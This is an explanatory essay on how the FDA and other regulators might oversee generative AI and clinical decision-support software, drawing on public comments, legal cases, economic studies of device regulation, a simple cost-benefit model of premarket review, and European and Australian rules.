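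Lenz doubts the agency will go through with it. FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows companies to provide some evidence after a product goes on sale, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the postmarket ideas may need new legal authority. Current quality rules require a company to retest a released product when the company changes the design, but a generative AI product can get worse without a design change.

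In an earlier FDA consultation, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed argued against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive. It preferred to rely on existing quality rules and international standards. If the FDA relaxes its requirements before sale and companies succeed in keeping monitoring optional, patients will lose some protection without gaining any in exchange.

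### When the company does not own the model

Few device companies train their own large language models. The insulin company would probably rent one from a big AI developer and might know little about its training data. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the AI developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. Device companies could then refer to the file, with permission, in their own submissions. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like these files to cover the model's design, the source of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of people, and a commitment to announce updates.

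The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials notes, and the device company would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. The main difficulty is getting AI developers to take part. They have customers in every industry, and the FDA recognizes that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A device company could refuse to buy from a developer without a file, but only if other developers offered one.

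The developer can also change the model without asking the device company. Suppose it releases an update that makes the model more cautious in conversation but slightly worse at arithmetic. The insulin chatbot then gives different doses, though the insulin company has not changed its product. The FDA asks how companies could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract could let the company keep an old version until it has tested the new one. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that companies rerun a fixed set of tests every night. A predetermined change control plan could then cover the switch, but only if the company knows about the change.

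### From a medical license to a device authorization

The idea of examining AI like a clinician came from outside the FDA. The agency cites two 2026 articles in particular: a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* and a related proposal by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*. Bakul Patel, who used to run the FDA's digital health center, and David Blumenthal had made the basic case in *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). The FDA generally asks for proof that a product is safe and effective for very specific clinical purposes, and a large language model does not have such specific purposes.

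Medicine already deals with this problem when it trains and licenses doctors. A medical license does not list the diseases a doctor may treat. Examiners test a sample of what the doctor knows, senior doctors supervise the early years of practice, and the doctor then sees cases that no exam covered. The FDA reasons similarly about chatbots, since no set of tests could include everything a patient might type. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, compares benchmarking to board exams and clinical confirmation to supervised practice.

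The FDA's proposal adopts clinician-style testing but not a general license. The agency says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A company would get authorization for one product with one intended use, so the insulin chatbot could not treat asthma just because it did well on the insulin tests. The amount of testing would also depend on the grid, whereas future dermatologists and heart surgeons take the same basic licensing exams. This makes the FDA's version easier to fit into existing law, but it does not really solve the problem that Patel and Blumenthal started with, because the maker of a general medical assistant would still have to define what the assistant is for.

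Lenz thinks much of the approach is familiar. She writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, and that it is not yet clear whether the new names will help or confuse. The five kinds of confirmation also have precedents among other devices.

### Passing the exam and caring for patients

The obvious objection to the analogy is that a good exam result does not show competence in care. We trust exams for doctors partly because people who can answer hard questions can nearly always do the easy things too, and because supervisors have watched them with patients for years. We can't safely assume either of a language model. GPT-4 scored high on written cases but did not clearly help the physicians who consulted it, and the tool in Nairobi improved the officers' notes without a clear gain for patients.

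The FDA accepts the point about benchmarks, which is why it added clinical confirmation. The objection is therefore strongest for products that would go through only the lighter kinds of confirmation, and the agency has not said which products those would be. The exam can also be more thorough for a chatbot than for a doctor, because testers can put a chatbot through 10,000 cases in an afternoon and repeat each one until they know how much its answers vary. There is good reason to test chatbots this thoroughly, since a chatbot repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used, while a doctor's bad habit harms only one practice's patients.

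The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, hospitals and AI developers, objects to the word "competency". In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to test whether a product performs particular tasks safely, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, "without implying that a system has human-like or generalized competence". This is good advice for the insulin chatbot, because its tasks are easy to list. It helps less with a general assistant, which has too many possible tasks to list.

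### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

**Business groups.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes for thinking about risk, but worries that the grid could become a "de facto new classification system" beside the existing three classes. A reviewer who saw an insulin chatbot in the top corner of the grid might start to demand class III evidence, whatever the product's legal class. For now, as WSGR notes, the grid does not decide a product's class or what evidence the FDA requires. But Covington also finds it unclear how the grid relates to the three classes. The FDA could easily clarify this in its next document.

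The Chamber also wants objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a product on the grid. It fears that a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to a large difference in what the FDA requires, and that companies would then design their products to avoid the stricter requirements. The fear is reasonable because critics say developers did this under the 2022 decision support guidance. The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. But its own example of a riskier product is one that recommends an immediate change in medication, so the insulin chatbot would also rank high by the Chamber's standard.

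AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, had already told the FDA after the November 2024 advisory meeting that the agency's existing powers were enough for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American College of Radiology disagreed and asked for updated pathways.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and other providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how safely their products perform, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The comparison with doctors fails most clearly here, because a doctor who makes a serious mistake can lose a license or a lawsuit and a chatbot cannot. Someone else has to be accountable for the chatbot's mistakes, and clinicians do not want that responsibility.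 In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association asked for monitoring after sale that varies with a product's risk, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Nearly everyone in this debate could agree with that, but the disagreements start with who decides where a product belongs on the grid.

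In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, criticizes the FDA for not mentioning neurodivergent users. The omission could matter because a chatbot has to judge danger partly from how people describe their symptoms, and it may misjudge those who describe them unusually. The FDA's list of subgroups already covers accents, dialects and literacy, so adding neurodivergent users would not be hard.

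### A device that does a doctor's work

Some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and warn of confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. If a program examines patients and prescribes, a state medical board could claim that the program is practicing medicine without a license. Its maker might then need approval from the FDA and from fifty states.

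The FDA has a fairly good case for regulating products like the insulin chatbot. A company sells the chatbot to treat a disease, which fits the legal definition of a device, and the 1997 limit on FDA interference in medical practice protects practitioners, not software. The agency has also already authorized software that makes a doctor's judgment on its own, IDx-DR, in 2018. Its case would be weaker if it began to certify general clinical competence, because that is much closer to how states license doctors.

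In 2022 the FDA gave up its precertification program for software companies after concluding that such a system would need an act of Congress. Reviewers can require monitoring through the special controls for a type of device, as they did for sepsis software in 2024. But a general policy of accepting weaker evidence before sale in exchange for stronger evidence afterwards would be harder to defend in court without approval from Congress.

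### Models that hospitals build for themselves

If makers must answer for their products, a hospital that builds its own model must answer for it too. In 2026 Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed a separate framework for models built by academic medical centers. The argument for this is that a large teaching hospital has the patient records, statisticians and clinicians to test a model on the people it will treat, and can correct it quickly. Researchers at a university hospital, for example, exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

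A hospital that tests its own model is judging its own work. The framework would also need a rule for sharing models with other hospitals, since a model that works in Boston may fail in a rural clinic. It would not help smaller hospitals, which mostly buy their software.

A court has already stopped the FDA from regulating another kind of in-house tool. Many laboratories design tests that only they run, and the FDA had left these laboratory-developed tests largely alone for decades. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have ended this hands-off approach over four years. Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. He held that such tests are professional services, not devices, and that Congress had put laboratories under a different law. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally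 withdrew the rule that September.

A hospital could make a similar argument about a model that its staff build and use on its own patients, since it sells nothing and the model is part of the care it provides. The argument is weaker for software in one respect. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software functions from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless if software could not be a device. But the same ruling would leave a larger gap in oversight for hospitals than for laboratories, because federal law requires laboratories to meet quality standards and hold a certificate whether or not the FDA reviews their tests. No comparable federal law covers the models that a hospital writes for itself.

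## Whether healthcare needs a stricter gate: the arguments and the evidence from past rule changes

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the possibility of accepting less proof before a product goes on sale, but many critics of clinical AI want the agency to require more. Some would narrow the 2016 exemption so that more decision support has to go through review, and others would demand better evidence for the devices that already do. People often treat these proposals as the same, but an argument for one may not support the other.

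### What patients and buyers cannot find out

Patients can't judge these tools because they rarely see them. Prictor (2022) points out in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* that patients are not the users of decision support and should meet its effects only through a clinician. She illustrates the danger with an invented case based on an American report. A drug database sorts some blood pressure drugs into three separate groups: alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects. The engineer who writes a program's alerts wrongly assumes that drugs in the third group also appear in the first two. A patient recovering from a heart attack is already on a drug from the third group, but the program finds no beta-blocker in the record and recommends one, following the guideline. The doctor agrees, and the patient dies at home three days later from an overdose.

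A doctor who checked the list of medications could have caught this error. The 2016 exemption depends on such checks, and Evans and others defend it for that reason. But the program cited a sound guideline, and in experiments doctors have done worst when the basis for bad advice looked sound. Premarket review might also have missed the error, unless a tester happened to try a drug from the third group.

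The same mistake would also reach every hospital that installed the program. Prictor cites a survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software, reported at least one malfunction in decision support. She also describes a program at Korea's largest acute care hospital meant to prevent excessive doses of dangerous drugs. It let through nine orders above the maximum before staff found an error in it.

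The best reply is that a software correction can spread as widely as the error. After the Korean staff fixed their program, they found no more such orders, and no similar fix can correct thousands of doctors at once. But hospitals have to install the correction, and many were slow to replace Epic's first sepsis model.

Hospitals could in principle protect patients by comparing products and buying the best, but Shah, who opposed the exemption, noted that only large providers have enough data to test complex algorithms. A government reviewer could examine a product once for everyone. Public disclosure might achieve much of this with less delay, but the federal government dropped its disclosure rule for predictive tools in October 2026.

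Companies also have little reason to pay for trials that nobody requires. The best evidence comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Private certifiers in Europe checked that a stent was safe, while the FDA also wanted proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomized trial. Only 20% of the stents sold in Europe but not America had a published trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. The published trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

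Defenders of the exemption can answer that FDA review has led to few trials of AI either, since the agency cleared at least 218 AI devices with no clinical performance study. This is a good argument against sending more software through the present process, but not against a process that requires trials, as the FDA did for stents.

### What the stent trials were worth

Grennan and Town also tested whether the extra American trials helped anyone. They used monthly prices and purchases to follow new stents in Europe, some of which were going through American trials at the same time. Doctors' use of the stents in trials became steadier and rose on average, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Their use of the other stents showed neither change. The economists estimate that doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, because nobody was systematically linking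 the stents to patients' outcomes.

They then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would bring the greatest total benefit to patients and companies. The best policy required trials 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's rules did. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from it, but American doctors could choose from only 11 stents on average, compared with 39 in Europe, and stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later.

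The result depends heavily on the product. If the quality of new stents had varied half as much, extra testing would have been worth almost nothing. If trials had cost five times as much, they could have deterred so many companies that the best amount of extra testing would have been zero. Both regions also required safety tests, so the study can't show what happens with products that face no review, such as exempt software.

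The finding that doctors learn little from ordinary use is the part most likely to hold for software. Stent specialists follow the research on their devices closely, but a sepsis alert goes to whoever is on the ward, and nobody routinely links its warnings to patients' outcomes. The 16-month figure should not carry over, because the company may have replaced the program by the time such a trial ends.

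### The Institute of Medicine's verdict on the 510(k)

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reported on whether the FDA's 510(k) process protects patients and promotes innovation. It concluded that the process cannot test safety and effectiveness as long as its standard is equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended that the FDA replace the process, instead of trying to improve it, with one that combines checks before and after sale.

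The committee thought the systems for detecting injuries were too weak for anyone to know whether cleared devices were dangerous. It warned that a problem can exist even if nobody has collected data on it. It also reported that an FDA working group had concluded in 2010 that the agency's tools for monitoring devices after sale could not substitute for a high-quality review beforehand.

The FDA kept the 510(k), and nearly all AI devices still reach the market through it. Its defenders can point out that special controls sometimes require real evidence, as they did for the eye tests that followed IDx-DR. The committee's verdict is a good argument for stronger special controls but a poor one for simply ending the exemption, which would send most decision support through the process the committee wanted to replace.

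### What review costs

Opponents of a stricter gate usually object first to delay. Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, surveyed over 200 medical technology companies. For high-risk devices, the companies reported an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval, against 11 months in Europe. Companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but even half that gap would be long. If a device saves lives, some patients die waiting for it, and injury reports don't record their deaths. The best reply is that the regulator does not yet know which devices save lives. For stents, Grennan and Town estimate that learning this was worth the delay.

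Review also takes longer for companies that go first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in review than the companies that followed it. She put the cost of such a delay at upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell once the FDA had published clear guidelines.

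AI devices seem to follow the same pattern. In 2024 the median De Novo review of a new kind of AI device took just over seven months longer than the median 510(k) review. The match with Stern's figure is partly coincidence, because she studied a more demanding route. Her finding about guidelines is encouraging for supporters of review because it suggests the FDA can shorten the delay by stating what it wants, without asking for less. It has not yet done this for generative AI.

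Another objection is that a premarket test evaluates a program at only one point in time. Innolitics makes this argument about generative AI, but it applies to simple programs too. A program that follows today's guideline correctly will be wrong when the guideline changes. Prictor quotes an informatics specialist who calls keeping up with every change "a daunting task". Change plans help a little, but only with changes that a company can foresee. Still, a premarket test can catch a program that is bad from the start, and many AI device recalls begin within a year of clearance.

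Stricter rules may also lead small developers to give up. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that about 90% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, and warns that onerous rules may lead them to withdraw products or delay launches. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of software makers' difficulties, finds that start-ups often lack the knowledge to get through the process and have to pay for that expertise. Hospitals that write their own programs would face the same costs without sales to cover them. The counterargument is that a company without the resources to test its product may also be unable to compensate the patients it injures.

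Finally, doctors make many errors without software. Randolph Miller argued in 1997 that computers had prevented a lot of serious harm, and researchers have since found that eye doctors examining the retina directly missed between a quarter and two thirds of diabetic retinopathy. This seems to be the strongest objection because it makes ordinary care the standard, and a program with many errors can still be better than that. However, it supports only programs that somebody has compared with ordinary care, and few companies make that comparison unless they have to.

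### What happened when the FDA loosened its rules

The FDA has moved many types of device into lower risk classes, which gives economists something close to an experiment. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, collected the reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked them to patents, FDA submissions, injury reports and insurance claims. He compared each reclassified type with similar types that the FDA had not moved, before and after the change. The FDA moved twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, from class III to class II on its own initiative. It moved a larger group, including ventilator tubing, from class II to class I, where makers generally need no premarket review.

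| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | At least 140% more | 62% more, though not statistically clear in the main comparison |
| New companies | From about one per device type every ten years to about seven | 72% more, counted from patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Reports of serious harm | No clear change overall, but hospitalizations may have risen | Hospitalizations 61% to 71% lower |

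The economist Alex Tabarrok, a long-standing critic of FDA caution, called an early version of Rogers's study "important and impressive" in Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022). In a 2023 brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers estimated that the country might be forgoing up to $55 billion a year by keeping 2,500 types of device in class II. That figure assumes these devices would respond to reclassification as the already reclassified types did.

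Rogers attributes the fall in injuries, the most surprising result, mainly to lawsuits. A company could often defend itself in court by showing that it had met class II requirements, and it lost that defense when its product moved to class I. Big companies, which have the most to lose, made the largest safety improvements. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defense, and injuries did not fall.

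Fiedler doubted the injury data in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a Brookings Institution response to an earlier version of the paper. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to class I happened at about the same time, so a change in who reported could look like a change in safety. In the 2025 version, Rogers partly addresses this by also measuring serious events as a share of all reports and, for 15 device types, dividing injuries by the number of procedures, with similar results. Fiedler also thought the results for moves out of class III probably do not apply to the devices the FDA left there. Rogers agrees that his estimates describe the lower-risk types within each class.

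These results are weaker evidence about decision software, because the FDA relaxed its rules for established products that it had regulated for years, and exempt software skipped that stage. Rogers found that safety improved only for mature devices. He estimates the break-even age at about 30 years for moves from class III to class II and 63 years for moves from class II to class I. Computer-aided detection for mammograms, which the FDA moved to class II in 2020, is not far from the first threshold, but autonomous eye tests, which date from 2018, are far from it.

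The maker of a class I device still has to register and report injuries, while the maker of exempt software has to do neither. So even the favorable half of Rogers's results does not show that removing all obligations is safe.

Lawsuits are also a weaker threat to software companies than to device makers. A broken catheter is easy to identify as the cause of an injury, but a wrong software recommendation usually appears in the record as the doctor's decision. Prictor concludes that under Australian law, too, the risk still falls mainly on the clinician, who must guard against errors by the system that is supposed to help. Rogers's findings on market entry probably do apply to software, which needs no factory, so review is likely to be a larger share of a small firm's costs.

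### When is the delay worth it?

A simple calculation shows which facts matter most. Suppose a share q of new tools is harmful and the rest help. Each year, a harmful tool does an amount of damage H and a helpful one does an amount of good B. Review catches a share c of the harmful tools and delays every other tool by d years. Without review, a tool would stay in use for T years before something newer replaced it.

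Each harmful tool that review catches saves T years of damage. Each one that it misses arrives d years late, which saves d years of damage. Each helpful tool also arrives d years late, which loses d years of benefit. Leaving aside the cost of review and the tools that companies never build because of it, the gate pays if

qH[cT + (1 − c)d] > (1 − q)Bd

Suppose a harmful tool does as much harm each year as a helpful tool does good, tools last five years, and review catches half of the harmful tools and delays the rest of the tools by one year, about the median for a new kind of AI device in 2024. If 20 of 100 tools are harmful, review prevents 50 years of harm by blocking 10 of them and another 10 years by delaying the other 10. But delaying the 80 helpful tools loses 80 years of benefit, so review does more harm than good. If 30 are harmful, review prevents 90 years of harm and loses 70 years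 of benefit. The harm prevented equals the benefit lost when 25% of tools are harmful.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last three rows, hospitals remove harmful tools some time after launch even without a gate.

| Assumption changed | Share of harmful tools above which the gate pays |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Review takes five months, like a typical 510(k) | 13% |
| Harm is five times as large as benefit | 6% |
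| Review catches only one harmful tool in five | 36% |
| Hospitals remove harmful tools after two years | 50% |
| Hospitals remove harmful tools after one year | 67% |
| Hospitals remove harmful tools after six months | 80% |

Quick removal of harmful tools weakens the case for the gate for two reasons. If a harmful tool would be removed after a year, catching it beforehand prevents only a year of damage. Delay also no longer reduces the damage from tools that review misses, because they still do a year of damage, only later. If R is the number of years a harmful tool is in use before removal, the condition becomes qHcR > (1 − q)Bd, as long as R is at most T − d.

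So good monitoring can partly substitute for a gate, but the United States does not have it for exempt software. Hospitals were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after researchers published its weaknesses. If that is typical, the rows about quick removal describe a system that has yet to be built.

Nobody has measured q or c. Recall rates are no substitute, since a useless or harmful program can run for years without a recall. Many programs are probably neither harmful nor helpful, and the formula leaves them out even though they cost money and take up attention. Rogers's work suggests that the tools never built could be the largest omission, and counting them would raise every threshold in the table. Counting other omitted effects would lower the thresholds, because some makers would improve a bad product to pass, and doctors might make more use of a tool that had passed.

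The row on severe harm supports different rules for different tools. A smoking reminder can hardly hurt anyone, so even a short delay is hard to justify. For software that sets insulin doses, a gate could be justified even if only a few percent of products were harmful.

### Europe's wider gate

The European Union has tried the broad version of a stricter gate. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (a government-supervised private certifier) has to assess it. Europe has no counterpart to the American exemption, so even a program that lists three antibiotics for pneumonia needs outside review. Many older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

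Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report that devices take a median of about 19 to 22 months to get from application to certificate. A delay that long raises the break-even share in the calculation from 25% to about a third. From February 2027, notified bodies will have to meet maximum times for each phase of an assessment and publish how long their work takes and what it costs.

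In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen its medical device rules. Its evaluation had found that patients were beginning to benefit from safer devices and more transparency, but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". The new Rule 11 would put medical software in class I, where makers certify their own products, with several exceptions that depend on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software "drives" or merely "informs" care.

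Lawyers disagree about what the proposal would change. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reads it as a fundamental shift that makes class I the normal class for software. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. COCIR, the trade association for imaging and health IT companies, takes the second view in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). It explains that one exception puts software for non-serious situations in class IIa, and the others cover serious and critical situations. Because software takes the highest class that applies, nothing seems to be left for class I.

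COCIR would base the classes on whether a health professional oversees the software. A program for critical situations would be in class III if it acted without oversight and in class IIa if a professional oversaw it. The association argues that authorities can check oversight by asking whether a professional reviews the output and can reject it. It also complains that under the Commission's text a maker could choose its product's class by writing "inform" instead of "drive" in the description.

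That complaint is fair, but COCIR's own wording has a similar weakness, because the class would depend on whether the maker *intends* a professional to oversee the output. Evans and Ossorio found the same gap in the American exemption. In trials, clinicians overseeing the output have caught some errors and missed many others, so their oversight may not justify a drop of two classes.

The European Parliament's health committee has backed a version of the proposal that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. RAPS also reports that the proposal borrows the American idea of change plans for software. The EU has postponed until August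 2028 the AI Act's extra obligations for devices that contain AI.

It is hard to tell from Europe's experience whether stricter rules protect patients. In a London School of Economics blog post, Grennan and Town called the stricter European rules a "step in the right direction", at least on the evidence from stents. But Azamatov and colleagues found that research on the new regulation is weakest on how it affects health systems. They also found that digital health products and wearables, which are mostly in lower risk classes, were growing faster than the most heavily regulated products. That could be because regulation slows growth, or only because apps are newer than implants.

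### Australia's lighter exemption

In 2021, Australia took a position between the American and European ones. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, set conditions similar to the American ones, exempting decision support software from registration if it advises health professionals without replacing their judgment and does not directly process medical images or signals from other devices.

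An exempt program in Australia, however, remains a medical device. It must still meet basic safety and performance principles, and its supplier must notify the regulator and report serious problems. An American company that decides its program is exempt has no such duties. Australia's approach puts little burden on companies and gives the regulator a list of products and some chance of hearing about harm, both of which the FDA lacks. But it still relies on clinicians to catch errors, which is Prictor's main concern, and injury reports detect bad predictions as poorly in Australia as anywhere else.

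### Options between a gate and no gate

The FDA could allow a product to be sold for a limited time and withdraw permission unless the company produced good results. Lee and colleagues proposed something like this for devices without prospective tests. Grennan and Town estimate that patients and companies could gain up to 18% more if doctors learned as much from stents on the market as from trials, at no extra cost. In that case, there would be no reason for extra trials before sale. They found no such learning in practice, so the gain depends on someone paying to collect and publish the data.

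The earlier calculation can be used to compare conditional permission with a gate. Suppose 25 of 100 tools are harmful, and harm and benefit are equal in size. The one-year gate prevents 75 years of harm but loses 75 years of benefit, so there is no net gain. If instead every tool goes on sale at once and a two-year license removes half of the harmful ones, that prevents about 37 years of harm and loses no benefit. But if harm is five times as large as benefit, the gate does better, with a net gain equal to 300 years of benefit, against about 187 for the license. Conditional permission therefore suits tools whose mistakes are mild. It also needs a regulator willing to take a popular product away from hospitals, and the FDA seems never to have used its existing power to bring exempt software back under device regulation.

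Regulators could also require trials only for high-risk uses. The Swedish breast screening trial showed that companies and hospitals can run a very large trial when the question is important enough. Requiring one for every assistant would be unreasonable, since the tool in Nairobi would have needed an even larger trial to show a meaningful difference. The line between high-risk and low-risk uses is hard to draw, as the European dispute over "drive" and "inform" shows, and a company near the line will describe its product as low-risk.

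Hospitals could test each tool on their own patients before switching it on. Local testing finds problems that no central review can, such as the very different thresholds that Epic's revised sepsis model needed at different health systems. But the smallest hospitals, which have the least data, would find it hardest. They could pool their records, or a vendor could run the same test for all its customers, with someone independent checking the results. Local tests usually measure accuracy, so they would rarely show whether patients do better.

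Lawmakers could make software companies pay for more of the harm their products cause. Rogers suggests requiring small device makers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine their products and charge more for dangerous ones. This would work best for errors that patients can discover. Requiring premarket approval, the strictest form of review, could weaken this approach by protecting software makers from lawsuits by patients their products hurt. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that such approval blocks many claims under state law.

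Insurers and governments could pay only for tools with good evidence. The EU is moving this way for some high-risk devices, and in October 2026 the Commission chose the first two for a joint clinical assessment, according to Azamatov and colleagues. Medicare already covers some treatments only for patients who take part in a study. Payment rules give a company a reason to run a trial but still let it sell its product. They work for a test with its own fee, such as an AI eye exam. A sepsis alert that comes with the hospital's record system has no separate fee for an insurer to withhold.
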